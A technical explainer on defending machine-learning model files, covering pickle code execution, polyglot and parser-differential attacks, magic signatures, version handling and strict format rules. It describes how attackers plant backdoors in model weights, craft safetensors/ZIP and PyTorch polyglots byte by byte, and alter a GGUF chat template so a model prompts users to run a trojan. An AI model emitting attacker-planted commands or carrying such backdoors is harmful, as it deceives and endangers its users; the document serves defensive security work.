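# Defending machine-learning model files: format design, integrity checks and safe acceptance

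## Model files and the attacks on them

A trained machine-learning model consists of weights and an architecture. The weights are a large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the model does its job well enough. Programs keep them in arrays called tensors. The architecture specifies which calculations to do with the weights, and in what order. To keep or share a model, a developer writes it to disk as one or more model files. Others usually download these files from a hub, a website for uploading and downloading models. The largest hub, run by Hugging Face, held over 2.1 million models when Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) surveyed it in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*.

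A download from a hub is usually a whole folder, or repository. Besides the weights and the architecture, it normally contains a configuration file with settings such as the number of layers. A language model also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model works on, and often a chat template, which arranges the user's messages in the form the model expects. Some releases include program code as well. Any of these parts can carry an attack. In the spring of 2026, somebody copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter release and added a script containing malware, along with instructions to run it. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the fake collected about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated that figure. Even a perfectly secure weights format would not have prevented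 this attack, because it did not involve the weights.

The parser is the part of a program that reads a file's bytes and turns them into objects. A typical parser for a weights file first reads a header, which might list a tensor of 16-bit numbers with 4,096 rows, starting at offset 20,480 (20,480 bytes from the start of the file). The parser reserves memory, copies the numbers into it and goes on to the next tensor. Whoever wrote the file chose every value the parser acts on. If that person is an attacker, the parser is usually the first part of the victim's software they can reach.

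### Five formats

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) compared fifteen model file formats in *Models Are Codes*. The five below cover most of the differences that matter for security.

| Format | Layout | What the file stores | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch (.pt, .pth, .bin) | ZIP archive with a pickle inside, plus raw tensor data | Weights, or a whole model object | Saving and sharing models within PyTorch |
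| safetensors | Short prefix, header in JSON (a plain-text data notation) giving each tensor's offsets, raw tensor data | Weights only | Releasing weights on hubs |
| GGUF | Header with counts, key-value metadata, tensor data | Weights, settings, tokenizer, chat template | Running language models on one's own computer |
| ONNX | Protocol Buffers, a compact binary encoding | Graph of operators, and weights | Moving a trained model to another framework to run it |
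| .keras | ZIP archive with a JSON description of the model, plus a weights file | Architecture, weights, training configuration | Saving and sharing whole Keras models |

Digregorio and colleagues classify such formats by whether they are self-contained and whether they are code-based or data-based. A self-contained format stores the architecture along with the weights, so one call restores the whole model; with safetensors, the user has to get the architecture elsewhere. A code-based format holds instructions for rebuilding the model's objects, while a data-based format only describes them.

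PyTorch's format is code-based because it contains a pickle. Pickle is Python's built-in way of storing objects, and a pickle file is a small program, as Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* explains. A simple virtual machine inside Python carries out the program's instructions in order until the object is complete. The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, but one instruction imports any Python function named in the file, and another calls it with arguments from the file. Loading a pickle therefore means running whatever its author wrote, and Python's documentation warns against opening one from an untrusted source.

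The other four are data-based, with some exceptions. A .keras file may contain a Lambda layer, which wraps an arbitrary Python function and stores its compiled code. ONNX describes a model as a graph of operators, which are named calculations such as matrix multiplication. It also allows custom operators from outside the standard set, whose code must be supplied separately. Safetensors has no place for code. Zhao and colleagues classed safetensors, GGUF and ONNX as safe from code injection as far as anyone knew in 2024, but JFrog (2025), a software-security company, lists GGUF models among those that can execute code when a user queries them. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown ways of running code through Keras and Skops, a library for storing scikit-learn models. Keras and Skops both describe their models in JSON.

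Safetensors has become the default for many leading models, according to *CryptoTensors* (2025), but pickle is still in use. In July 2024 Zhao and colleagues counted 335,893 models in PyTorch's format on Hugging Face, 51 percent of their total. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle in 929 of them, or 9.3 percent. Those 929 include releases by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and one of the files gets 7.2 million downloads a month. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first count covers nearly the whole hub and the second only recent, popular releases.

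A file's extension is weak evidence of its format. *PickleBall* (2025) sorted Hugging Face's models by extension, which is reasonable for a rough count. Qin and colleagues took 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle, checked those without a scan result from the hub, and found that 580 of the files they checked did not need pickle.

### What the attacker can do, and wants

The attacker considered here can create or alter a model file and deliver it to the victim, but can do nothing else. In Digregorio and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has no prior access to the victim's machine and cannot influence its software, its settings or the options the victim uses to load the file. The victim calls the framework's ordinary loading function.

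The two main ways to deliver the file are to upload it to a hub, disguised as something legitimate, and to send it directly by e-mail or through shared storage. Zhao and colleagues describe how an attacker can make an upload look credible by using a leaked access token to publish from a respected account, or by registering a name that a known organisation has abandoned, if it is available. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) adds interception, where the attacker replaces the file on its way to the victim.

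A malicious model file can benefit an attacker in two ways. One is code execution, in which the file makes the victim's machine run the attacker's instructions with the loading program's rights. Zhao and colleagues found a PyTorch repository whose model, when loaded, connected to an outside machine and gave it command-line access. The code may instead wait until the model makes its first prediction, but the harm is the same.

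The other harm is that the victim loads a model that looks like the expected one but has different weights or a different architecture. The attacker may have replaced the whole model or planted a backdoor in it. A backdoored model works normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, and then it gives the output the attacker wants. Nothing crashes and no unusual process starts, so antivirus software has nothing to detect.

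A sandbox, which cuts a program off from the rest of the machine and from the network, can keep hostile code from stealing files, but it does little against a backdoor, because the model's answers have to leave the sandbox for the model to be useful. Trail of Bits points out that malicious code in a pickle runs in an environment its author has never seen, where firewalls and restricted privileges may limit what it can do, and that the attacker can get around this by compromising the model itself. Code that runs during loading can change the weights in memory, and an attacker can write it to do so only on certain machines or at certain hours.

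Suha Sabi Hussain, a security engineer at Trail of Bits, named this combination an incubated ML exploit in her 2024 BSides Las Vegas talk, *Incubated Machine Learning Exploits*. It chains an input-handling bug, a fault in the code that reads a file, with a model backdoor. It is a special case of what she calls a hybrid ML exploit, which combines any system-security weakness with a weakness in the model. The term is useful because the two halves tend to be handled by different people, so someone who tests the model for odd behaviour may never look at the parser, and someone who audits the parser may not check which model it produced.

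### Two formats, or two readings

Many of these attacks work only if one program approves a file and another loads something different from it. An attacker can arrange this with a single file in two ways, which people often confuse.

A polyglot file is valid in two or more formats. Suppose a hub's checker identifies uploads by their first bytes. It reads one upload as a well-formed, harmless model in format A and accepts it. The server that will run the model expects format B, whose parsers look for a table of contents at the end of the file, so it loads a complete second model that the checker did not examine. Both programs have followed the rules of their format. ZIP archives keep their table of contents at the end, and two of the five formats, including PyTorch's, are ZIP archives. Researchers have built polyglots for PyTorch's format.

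A parser differential exists when two parsers for the same format read different content from the same file. For example, the header of a weights file might list the tensor "layer1" twice, with two different offsets. If the checker's parser keeps the first entry and the server's parser keeps the last, the checker approves one set of numbers and the server calculates with another. Polyglots call for firmer identification of files, but here the parsers already agree on the format. Preventing this differential requires a specification that forbids duplicate entries and parsers that enforce it.

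Appending a program to a model file does not by itself make the file a polyglot. In November 2026 a scan of Hugging Face found GGUF models with a Windows program after the weights. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how the attack worked. Programs that run GGUF models do not read past the weights, so the models loaded and worked as usual. Windows would not have run the files directly, because they began with GGUF's opening bytes instead of those of a Windows program. The attackers therefore altered the chat template so that the model began each answer with a command. Users were infected only if they pasted the command into a terminal, where it extracted the program from the model file and started it.

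A Hong Kong report on the same case, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026), adds that the models were clean at first and that the attackers changed the template on 26 November, once enough people had downloaded them. Analysts cited in the report point out that switching to safetensors would have stopped only part of the attack, because the format forbids trailing data but relies on a separate configuration for the chat template.

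A checker and a loader can also get different data because they read it at different times. Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for loading models, has a safeguard against running code the user has not approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that the check and the load used separate requests to the hub. Zafran Security, the firm that found the flaw, measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds in which an attacker could change the configuration. Because the two requests could return different files, this was neither a polyglot nor a differential. In May 2026, Hugging Face moved the check to the point of loading.

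### Six kinds of input-handling bug

Hussain's talk takes its framework from language-theoretic security (LangSec), which treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language with a grammar. Under LangSec, a program should recognise an input completely before acting on any part of it. LangSec sorts failures to do this into six classes, and Hussain applied each to model files.

- Non-minimalist input-handling code has more power than its job requires. Pickle is the plain case, since restoring an array of numbers should not involve calling arbitrary functions.
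- An input language can be too complex, so that nobody can check a file for everything it might express. Her example is a proof of concept that plants a backdoor through an ONNX file.
- Differing interpretations of the input language are the parser differentials described above; Trail of Bits found one when it audited the safetensors library.
- Shotgun parsing scatters the checks among the code that reads, so that the program acts on some values before it has validated others. Hussain puts polyglots made with safetensors files here.
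- Permissive processing of invalid input means accepting what the rules exclude. She cites attacks on restricted unpicklers, which are pickle readers that permit only certain functions.
- An incomplete protocol specification leaves cases open, and every programmer then settles them alone. Polyglots in PyTorch's formats come under this heading.

Polyglots appear in two of the six classes, which makes sense if the classes are read as causes, since more than one mistake can produce a polyglot. Ordinary bugs can also fit more than one class. huntr's *How to Hunt Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Model File Formats* describes GGUF loaders that read the number of metadata entries from the header, allocate memory based on that number and start writing. If the loader doesn't check the number first, it can write past the end of the allocated memory. This bug seems closest to shotgun parsing, though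 one could easily argue for permissive processing.

### How often it happens

Zhao and colleagues give the best-documented count. They ran their detector for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face that Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company, keeps on its own servers. As of July 2024, the detector had covered 705,991 model repositories and found 91 malicious models, about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a closely related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. Manual review showed that some of the 91 were researchers' demonstrations that did no direct harm.

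Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports a much larger number. By 1 April 2025, the company's scanner had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and had flagged 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each flagged model stands for one repository, that is one in 27. The two results do not contradict each other, because they count different things. Protect AI flags any ability to execute code, whatever the author's intention. In its tests of scanners, *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) also separates whether a file could run code from whether it is malicious.

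Very few of the flagged files seem to be attacks. JFrog reviewed the models that Hugging Face marked "unsafe" after pickle scanning and judged more than 96 percent of them false alarms. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it had an incentive to find a high number, but independent work also suggests that false alarms are common. Many of them come from getattr, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. Legitimate model files use it to rebuild the model, but an attacker could use it to fetch something dangerous. Zhao and colleagues found it 3,775 times in model files and saw no malicious use. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand all 21 pickle files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in their sample of popular repositories and found every one benign. Malicious files are unlikely to turn up in popular repositories, so this is better evidence about false alarms than about how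 rare attacks are.

Newer counts of confirmed cases remain small relative to the size of the hub. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reports 495 malicious models on Hugging Face with working payloads, including remote-control connections and credential theft. This is again the vendor's own count. According to the same report, 1.4 million new models were published there in 2025. The November 2026 scan that uncovered the doctored GGUF files covered 3.27 million repositories and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. All five were GGUF releases, and the scan's makers published a tool that inspects GGUF files, so the count presumably covers only that format.

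So an "unsafe" label usually means that a file could do harm, and each of these counts includes at most hundreds of confirmed attacks. Those counts are probably too low. JFrog describes a model that the hub had marked safe even though it fetched and ran a second, malicious model when loaded. More importantly, these surveys looked almost entirely for code. Protect AI's scanner also looks for some backdoors built into a model's architecture, but none of the surveys counted models whose weights someone had secretly altered, and there is no good estimate of how many exist.

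Defending against these attacks means answering four questions about a model file. The first is what type of file it is. The extension does not settle this, and a polyglot works because two programs identify the same file as different types. The second is whether every program reads the file the same way. If the checker and the server use different parsers, passing the check does not guarantee that the file is safe on the server. The third is what the file can make the machine do, which is nearly anything for a pickle but very little for a safetensors file. The fourth is whether the file has been changed. The GGUF models of November 2026 were clean when most of their users first downloaded them and were altered later.

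## Magic signatures and version numbers

Programs usually identify a file's type by its magic signature, a fixed byte sequence at a set position in every file of that format. GGUF files start with the four bytes 47 47 55 46 in hexadecimal, which spell "GGUF" as text. A parser checks these bytes and stops if they are wrong. This catches nearly all accidents, such as a file with the wrong extension. However, an attacker can write the correct signature into a malicious file, so the check helps against attacks only under certain conditions.

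### The argument for offset zero

Suppose a hub's checker reads uploads as GGUF, while the victim's server reads them as ZIP archives. The GGUF parser requires the byte 47 at offset zero. Suppose also that the ZIP parser requires the usual opening bytes of a ZIP file, 50 4B 03 04, at offset zero. An attacker then can't make a polyglot file that both parsers accept, whatever the rest of the file contains, because its first byte can't be both 47 and 50.

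This argument assumes that the two magic signatures overlap. If one occupied offsets 0 to 3 and the other offsets 4 to 7, a file could contain both. It also assumes that both parsers check for their signature, reject any file that fails the check, and receive the same bytes.

In practice, enforcement is the weak point. If the ZIP parser accepts an archive with other data in front of it, an attacker can make a polyglot by appending a ZIP archive to a complete GGUF file. The GGUF parser's check at offset zero does not catch this, because the file does begin with the right four bytes. The argument therefore fails if even one parser is lax, and the designers of the strict format have no control over that parser. For the same reason, a magic signature provides no protection if programs write it into files but never check it when reading.

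In *Mitra and Mocky*, Albertini calls it a half-measure to start parsing at offset zero without enforcing a magic signature there. His example combines MP4 video with PostScript, a language for describing printed pages. Parsers for both start at offset zero, but neither format requires specific bytes there. An MP4 file starts with the length of its first block, and Albertini chose a length whose bytes can also be parsed as PostScript.

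He adds that if formats enforced magic signatures at the very beginning of the file, abuse and confusion would become impossible. This would prevent confusion between two such formats, but it would not prevent all abuse, since the doctored GGUF models of November 2026 all had a correct magic signature.

The two parsers may also receive different bytes. Albertini describes near-polyglots, files that would become valid in another format if a few bytes at the start changed. Decryption or reordered network packets can change those bytes. A checker should therefore examine a file in the form the loader will receive, after any decryption or unpacking.

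A correct magic signature is weak evidence that the rest of the file is valid. Albertini uses the term mock file for data that has the right bytes at the right offset and may have nothing else. Some tools identify the two bytes FF D8 alone as a JPEG image. The standard Unix file identification program, *file*, tries its patterns in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out which match it will report first. It tests for tar archives before anything else and accepts a correct tar checksum even if the tar magic signature is missing. Albertini used this to make the program report a working PDF as a tar archive. When accepting models, it is therefore safer to decide on the format in advance and run that format's full parser on the file than to rely on a general tool's best guess.

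### Where formats put their magic signatures

The specifications of the common formats differ a good deal on this point. The table also includes HDF5 and FlatBuffers, which are not among the five, because model files often use them.

| Format | Identifying bytes | Position | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF | 47 47 55 46 | Offset 0 | GGUF models |
| ZIP | 50 4B 05 06, which open the archive's end record | Within the last 65,557 bytes | PyTorch, .keras |
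| HDF5 | 89 48 44 46 0D 0A 1A 0A | Offset 0, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and so on, doubling | Older Keras models (.h5), weights inside .keras |
| FlatBuffers | Four characters chosen for each application, optional | Offset 4 | TensorFlow Lite, with "TFL3" |
| Protocol Buffers | None | None | ONNX |
| safetensors | None | None | safetensors |

Most ZIP archives begin with 50 4B 03 04, because those bytes precede each stored file. But a ZIP reader normally starts from the end record, which gives the position of the table of contents. This allows self-extracting archives, where a small program sits in front of the data and unpacks it. Many ZIP readers therefore accept arbitrary data before the archive, and any model format built on ZIP inherits this behavior unless its own parser rejects such data.

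The specification for HDF5, a format for scientific data, also lets users put their own data at the start of a file. A reader looks for the magic signature at each permitted offset in turn, so an HDF5 file can begin with another format's signature. Albertini calls such ignored space a cavity. The DICOM format for medical images has a 128-byte cavity, which he says makes it easy to combine with TIFF images.

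FlatBuffers, a compact binary encoding, uses the first four bytes of a file for the position of its main table and puts the identifier after them. TensorFlow Lite's identifier, "TFL3", therefore doesn't overlap with ZIP's opening bytes, so one file can contain both. FlatBuffers also leaves it to the program to check the identifier, so a program can read the data without checking it.

ONNX files usually begin with the byte 08, but only because most software writes the format version field first. Protocol Buffers allows fields in any order, so a parser can't reject a file for starting with a different byte. A program has to parse the file to find out whether it is ONNX.

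### One file, two PyTorch models

The term "PyTorch file" covers several formats. Fickling, a Trail of Bits tool for analysing pickle files, distinguishes eight, according to Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems*. The numbers in the formats' names refer to PyTorch releases. TorchScript is a way of saving a PyTorch model so that it can run without Python.

| Format | Container | Contents that identify it |
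|---|---|---|
| PyTorch v0.1.1 | tar archive | sys_info, pickle, storages and tensors |
| PyTorch v0.1.10 | None | Several pickles, one after another |
| TorchScript v1.0 | ZIP archive | model.json |
| TorchScript v1.1 | ZIP archive | model.json and attributes.pkl |
| TorchScript v1.3 | ZIP archive | data.pkl and constants.pkl |
| TorchScript v1.4 | ZIP archive | data.pkl, constants.pkl and a version file set at 2 or higher |
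| PyTorch v1.3 | ZIP archive | data.pkl |
| PyTorch model archive | ZIP archive | Python code files and pickles |

Six of the eight PyTorch file formats are ZIP archives, so a checker has to tell them apart by the names of the files inside. PyTorch's loading function, torch.load, reads PyTorch v0.1.1, v0.1.10 and v1.3 and TorchScript v1.4. Of these, PyTorch v1.3 is the most common. TorchServe, a program that runs PyTorch models on a server, expects a PyTorch model archive instead. Fickling also recognises abandoned formats such as TorchScript v1.1, because parsers outside PyTorch may still read them.

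An attacker can make a polyglot of the PyTorch v0.1.10 and model archive formats by appending a model archive to an old PyTorch file, as Trail of Bits did. Python's pickle machine halts at an instruction called STOP, so data after STOP has no effect on it. ZIP readers start at the end of the file, and many never check whether the archive begins at offset zero. A pickle followed by a ZIP archive is therefore valid as both. The same method works here because a v0.1.10 file is a stack of pickles and the parser for model archives accepts data in front of the archive. A program that expects the old format loads one model from the resulting file, while TorchServe loads another.

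Fickling can build this polyglot for testing with a single command. When Trail of Bits ran Fickling's identification function on the result, it returned PyTorch v0.1.10 as the most likely format and the model archive as another valid one. Listing both formats is more useful to a checker than giving a single answer, because having two valid formats is reason enough to reject a file.

This was a demonstration, and Trail of Bits does not report any attack that used it. Both formats can run code anyway, so an attacker would mainly gain a way past a checker that examines only one of the two models. For this pair of formats, either of two changes would be enough to prevent it. The parser for model archives could require 50 4B 03 04 at offset zero, or the loader for the old format could reject any data left over after the model.

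PyTorch's old format includes an identifying number and a version number, and torch.load checks both, but each is stored as a pickle. The loader therefore has to run the file's first pickle before it can tell whether the file is the right type, and by then a malicious pickle may already have executed its code. A magic signature has to be readable as plain bytes, before the parser acts on anything else in the file.

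### The first eight bytes of a safetensors file

A safetensors file begins with an eight-byte number that gives the length of its header. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), the report on Trail of Bits' audit, points out that an attacker can choose this length so that its bytes match another format's magic signature. The file can then pass for the other format even if that format does not allow data before its signature.

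The number is little-endian, meaning that the least significant byte comes first. To imitate the opening of a ZIP archive, the attacker writes 50 4B 03 04 followed by four zero bytes. In decimal the first four bytes are 80, 75, 3 and 4, and each position is worth 256 times the one before:

80 + 75 × 256 + 3 × 65,536 + 4 × 16,777,216 = 67,324,752

The parser takes this as a header length of about 67 megabytes, which is within the 100,000,000-byte limit set in *tensor.rs*, the source code of version 0.7.0 of the reference parser. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* gives the same limit in its description of the format. The file must really contain a header that long, but the attacker can fill most of it with spaces, which the format allows at the end of the header.

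The same trick fails for GGUF. A file in the current version, 3, starts with 47 47 55 46 03 00 00 00. Read as a header length, those bytes give 14,064,895,815 bytes, about 140 times the limit. Even if the version bytes were zeros, the four letters would give 1,179,993,927 bytes, which is still over the limit.

More generally, a header length of at most 100,000,000 bytes must have a fourth byte no higher than 05 and zeros in the next four. Letters, digits and punctuation marks all have byte values of 20 or more in hexadecimal, so the limit rules out every magic signature with one of them in fourth place. ZIP's signature gets through because its fourth byte is 04. Hugging Face introduced the limit to keep parsers from reading enormous headers. Its effect on polyglots is a side benefit, so Dahlgren and colleagues advise taking polyglots into account if anyone changes the limit. A checker could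 also set a stricter maximum of 16,777,215 bytes, which would require a fourth byte of zero and so block the imitation of ZIP too. Few real models should need a header near that size.

An ordinary ZIP archive would exceed the header-length limit. Bytes 4 and 5 typically hold the ZIP version needed to unpack the first file, often 20, which makes the header length 85,966,670,672. To pass, the attacker has to set this field to zero, which a ZIP reader will accept if it rejects only versions newer than it supports.

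Hugging Face's format description also requires the header to begin with "{", the character that opens a JSON object. This fixes the byte at offset 8 as 0x7B, giving safetensors something like a one-byte magic signature. A file cannot be valid both as safetensors and in a format that requires a different byte at that offset. However, one byte gives little protection, and the reference parser does not enforce the rule. In *tensor.rs*, the check for this character is commented out, with a note to add it "when we move to 0.4.0". The version 0.3.3 documentation already contained the rule, and the check was still inactive in 0.7.0.

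The gap is narrow, because the JSON parser that runs next accepts only an object. JSON allows spaces, tabs and line breaks before an object, so the header can begin only with "{" or one of those characters. Still, a stricter parser would reject some files that the reference parser loads.

The header text also conflicts with GGUF, regardless of the size limit. GGUF stores the number of tensors in the eight bytes from offset 8, where the safetensors JSON header begins. The lowest byte that JSON text can contain is a tab, 09, so a GGUF parser would read a tensor count of at least 650 quadrillion, which any sensible check would reject.

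Dahlgren and colleagues built four working polyglots, which combined safetensors with .keras, PDF, ZIP and TFRecords, a TensorFlow format for storing data. Safetensors and TFRecords files both begin with a length instead of a magic signature, so their first eight bytes don't conflict. But the polyglots were possible mainly because the safetensors library accepted extra data after the last tensor, where an attacker could append a whole ZIP archive. Hugging Face corrected this during the audit. Its format description now requires tensors to cover the entire data area, which Hugging Face claims prevents polyglots.

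A file can still contain a readable ZIP archive when every byte belongs to a tensor, because a tensor can hold any bytes. If the archive sits at the end of the last tensor, a ZIP reader that starts from the end of the file will find it. To put it there, the attacker has to declare an extra tensor or overwrite part of a real one. A loader that compares the list of tensors with the architecture would detect the extra tensor, but probably not the overwritten data. To close this gap, either the ZIP reader must require 50 4B 03 04 at offset zero or the checker must look for a second format.

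### What a version number must make a parser do

Formats change, so a file must indicate which version of the format it uses. The version number should come right after the magic signature, before any field whose meaning depends on it. If the parser supports that version, it applies that version's rules. Otherwise, it must stop with an error rather than fall back on other rules, such as those of the newest version it supports.

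A parser that ignores the version number can misread a GGUF file. Version 1 of the format stored the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries in four bytes each, and version 2 gave each number eight bytes. If a parser applied the version 2 rules to a version 1 file with 300 tensors and 20 metadata entries, it would read the two numbers as a single tensor count of 85,899,346,220. If it then tried to reserve memory for that many tensors, it would at best crash.

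GGUF stores its version as a four-byte number at offset 4. llama.cpp, the most widely used program for running GGUF models, rejects files with a version newer than it supports and no longer accepts version 1. The check also catches files that store their numbers most significant byte first, which version 3 permits for machines that do the same. On an ordinary computer, llama.cpp reads the version of such a file as 50,331,648 and rejects it. Checking the version also effectively extends the magic signature from four bytes to eight, or slightly less if the parser accepts several versions. This resolves the conflict with "TFL3", which would have to occupy the same four bytes as the version.

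ONNX needs two kinds of version number, because a file can have a familiar structure and still use operators whose meaning has changed. One number gives the version of the file's structure, and a separate list gives the name and version of each operator set the model uses. For example, the meaning of Softmax, an operator that turns a row of numbers into proportions that add up to one, changed in version 13 of the standard operator set. Up to version 12, it treated everything after an array's first dimension as one long row by default. From version 13, it works along the last dimension only. The two versions give different results for the same three-dimensional array, so a program that guessed the wrong one would run the model without any error and produce wrong answers.

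The other formats record less. A current PyTorch archive contains a small file called "version", which Fickling uses to recognise TorchScript v1.4. A .keras archive has a metadata file that records the Keras release that wrote the archive. The release number helps when someone investigates a problem, but it isn't a format version, because a new release may change nothing about the format, or several things at once. Safetensors has no version field. A publisher could put a version in the header's optional free-form notes, but parsers aren't required to read it.

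### Silent fallback to an older format

A parser can identify an old format correctly and still put the user at risk if it switches to an older loading routine that lacks the new one's protections. Keras did this until 2025. Its load_model function has a setting called safe_mode, on by default, which blocks Lambda layers that contain stored code. But when a file's name ended in .h5 or .hdf5, the extensions of Keras's older HDF5 format, load_model handed the file to an older routine. *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), an advisory in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, includes the relevant code, which passed on two of the user's other settings but left out safe_mode. The older routine then ran any code in a Lambda layer without a warning, even if the user had set safe_mode=True.

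The flaw, CVE-2025-9905, affected Keras 3.0.0 to 3.11.2. An attacker needed only an ordinary Lambda layer and an old file extension. By naming the file, the attacker also chose which routine would load it.

The Keras documentation did say that safe_mode applied only to the newer format. The person who reported the flaw asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect to happen, and none of them expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. A survey by Digregorio and colleagues also suggests that people trust the setting. They showed 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models two pieces of Keras code that differed only in this setting. With safe_mode off, 44 of them worried that the file could run arbitrary code, compared with 8 when it was on. The sample is small, but a setting that people rely on this much should never fail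 silently.

Google's security team declined to act on the flaw because it did not consider safe_mode reliable enough to be a security boundary. The reporter then proposed that Keras raise an error whenever someone loads an .h5 file with safe_mode on. The Keras developers instead fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3 by passing safe_mode to the old routine and making it block Lambda layers there too. Both approaches were sensible, but the developers' fix is more convenient for users because harmless old models still load. However, the developers must now keep two routines equally strict.

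Skops had a similar flaw in the code that writes a model's documentation page. This code loads the model to describe it. If the file was a ZIP archive, as a genuine Skops file is, the library used its own loader, which checks every object's type against a list of trusted types. Otherwise it used joblib, a pickle-based loader without those checks. OSV's *CVE-2025-54886* confirms that it gave no warning when it did so. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54886* (2025) dates the advisory to 7 August 2025. Version 0.13.0 uses joblib only if the user explicitly allows pickle.

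Keras had chosen its loader by the file's name, whereas Skops checked the content, which is normally the better method. Skops detected that the file was not in its own format, but then tried another loader instead of stopping. Checking the content even made this attack harder to spot, because a pickle could be named "model.skops" and look like a Skops file both to the user and to Picklescan, one of the scanners on Hugging Face. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their malicious pickle with the extension .skops, Picklescan labelled it "not a pickle", though it recognised the same file as .pkl, .pt, .h5 and .onnx. Two other scanners on the hub caught it, so the final label was still "Unsafe".

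### What it costs to retire an old version

The simplest way to avoid such fallbacks is to delete the old loading routine, but people have years of models in old formats, and some need them to reproduce published results or keep a product running. Digregorio and colleagues found that after Keras 3.9.0 came out with critical security fixes, Keras 2 releases from 2023 still had considerably more downloads than most of the newer Keras 3 releases. They don't treat this as rigorous proof, but it suggests that many users would stay on an old release if a new one stopped reading their files, and would then miss the new release's security fixes.

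A reasonable compromise is for the library to drop the old format and for a separate tool to convert old files to the new one. The risk then arises once per model instead of at every load, because a malicious pickle still runs its code when the tool loads it. Files from strangers therefore need a converter that runs in a sandbox or never executes the pickle.

Where a library has to keep the old format, the best default seems to be what Skops does, which is to refuse the old format, explain why, and let the user enable it for a particular file. Extending the new protections to the old format, as Keras did, works only if the old format allows it, and no setting can make an unrestricted pickle safe. A format can also remain in use after one library retires it, which is why Fickling still looks for formats that PyTorch has abandoned.

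Safetensors shows how a magic signature and a version number become harder to add over time. In 2023, Dahlgren and colleagues recommended adding both before the format spread further, but Hugging Face's format description of July 2026 still had neither. In April 2026 the project moved from Hugging Face to a neutral host (PyTorch Foundation, 2026). In *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, Hugging Face promises that existing files will keep working exactly as before and mentions plans to use the format inside PyTorch itself.

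A new edition of safetensors could still open with a magic signature without being confused with the current one. The first eight bytes of every valid file today form a number no greater than 100,000,000. If the new signature, read as a number, exceeded this limit, existing parsers that apply the limit would reject the file as having too large a header, and new parsers could recognise both editions from those bytes. However, publishers could not use the new edition until most programs that read safetensors had been updated, and each additional program that reads the format makes that wait longer.

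## Strict specification and validation

After identifying a file's format and version, a parser still has to interpret the rest of the file the same way every other parser does. Parsers tend to disagree on cases the specification doesn't cover, such as the duplicate tensor names described earlier. If the specification has no rule for duplicates, a parser that keeps the first entry and one that keeps the last both comply. Their programmers may never notice the difference, because ordinary files don't contain duplicate names.

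Each gap of this kind multiplies the number of possible parsers. If a specification leaves ten cases open, with two reasonable choices in each, 2^10 = 1,024 different parsers comply with it. Two programmers choosing at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing on all ten cases. Real programmers agree more often because they copy from one another, but an attacker needs only one case where the checker and the loader differ. Optional features add to the problem, since some parsers support them and others ignore them.

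### Disagreements between ZIP parsers

ZIP is a well-studied example, and it matters here because PyTorch and .keras files are ZIP archives. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen et al., 2025) compared 50 ZIP parsers in 19 languages. Almost all of the 1,225 pairs of parsers disagreed about some kind of archive. The researchers sorted the disagreements into 14 types, ten of them new, and attributed them to an imprecise specification.

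ZIP stores some information twice. The name and size of each stored file appear in front of its data and again in the table of contents at the end of the archive. If the two copies differ, a parser has to use one or the other. An archive can also contain two files with the same name. Keras keeps a model's architecture in config.json, so an attacker could put two files with that name into a .keras archive. If the checker reads the first and Keras loads the second, Keras will use an architecture that was not checked.

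You et al. also altered a signed Java archive nested inside another archive, and Spring Boot, a Java application framework, still accepted the signature. A digital signature doesn't help if the code that verifies the file and the code that loads it read different contents from it.

Python, the language of most model software, has had vulnerabilities in how it handles archives. Alpha-Omega (2025), a project that funds open-source security work, lists ten, nine of them from 2024 and 2025. One of these, CVE-2024-0450, allowed a small archive with overlapping files to unpack to an enormous amount of data. Python's ZIP module now rejects such archives.

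A strict validator for a ZIP-based model file should reject an archive if two stored files share a name or overlap, if the two recorded copies of a file's name or size differ, or if any bytes lie outside the archive's structures. The designer of a new format can avoid most of these checks by not using ZIP.

### Rules for a strict format

A specification prevents such disagreements by settling every case in advance. These rules cover the cases that matter most for model files:

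- The same content always has the same encoding. The specification fixes the order of entries, the way to write numbers and the amount of padding, and parsers reject every other form.
- Every byte of the file belongs to a field that the specification defines. If the format needs padding, the specification gives its exact length and value.
- The tensors fill the data area without gaps or overlaps.
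- No name occurs twice. The parser compares names after decoding them, because JSON allows "\u0061" as another way to write "a".
- The parser checks every calculation on values from the file for overflow. Most programming languages store integers in a fixed number of bits, and a result that needs more bits can wrap around to a small number.
- Every count and length has a maximum, which the parser enforces before it reserves any memory.
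- The parser validates the whole header before the program uses any part of it.

Safetensors doesn't follow the first rule, because its specification allows spaces at the end of the header but doesn't require them. The reference library pads the header to a multiple of eight bytes, which lets a program use the numbers directly from the file. But iankronquist found a released model with a header of 38,613 bytes, so its tensors began at the odd offset 38,621 (*model.safetensors file's tensors are all odd aligned causing performance issues*). This only affected speed, but it shows that different programs handle the same option differently.

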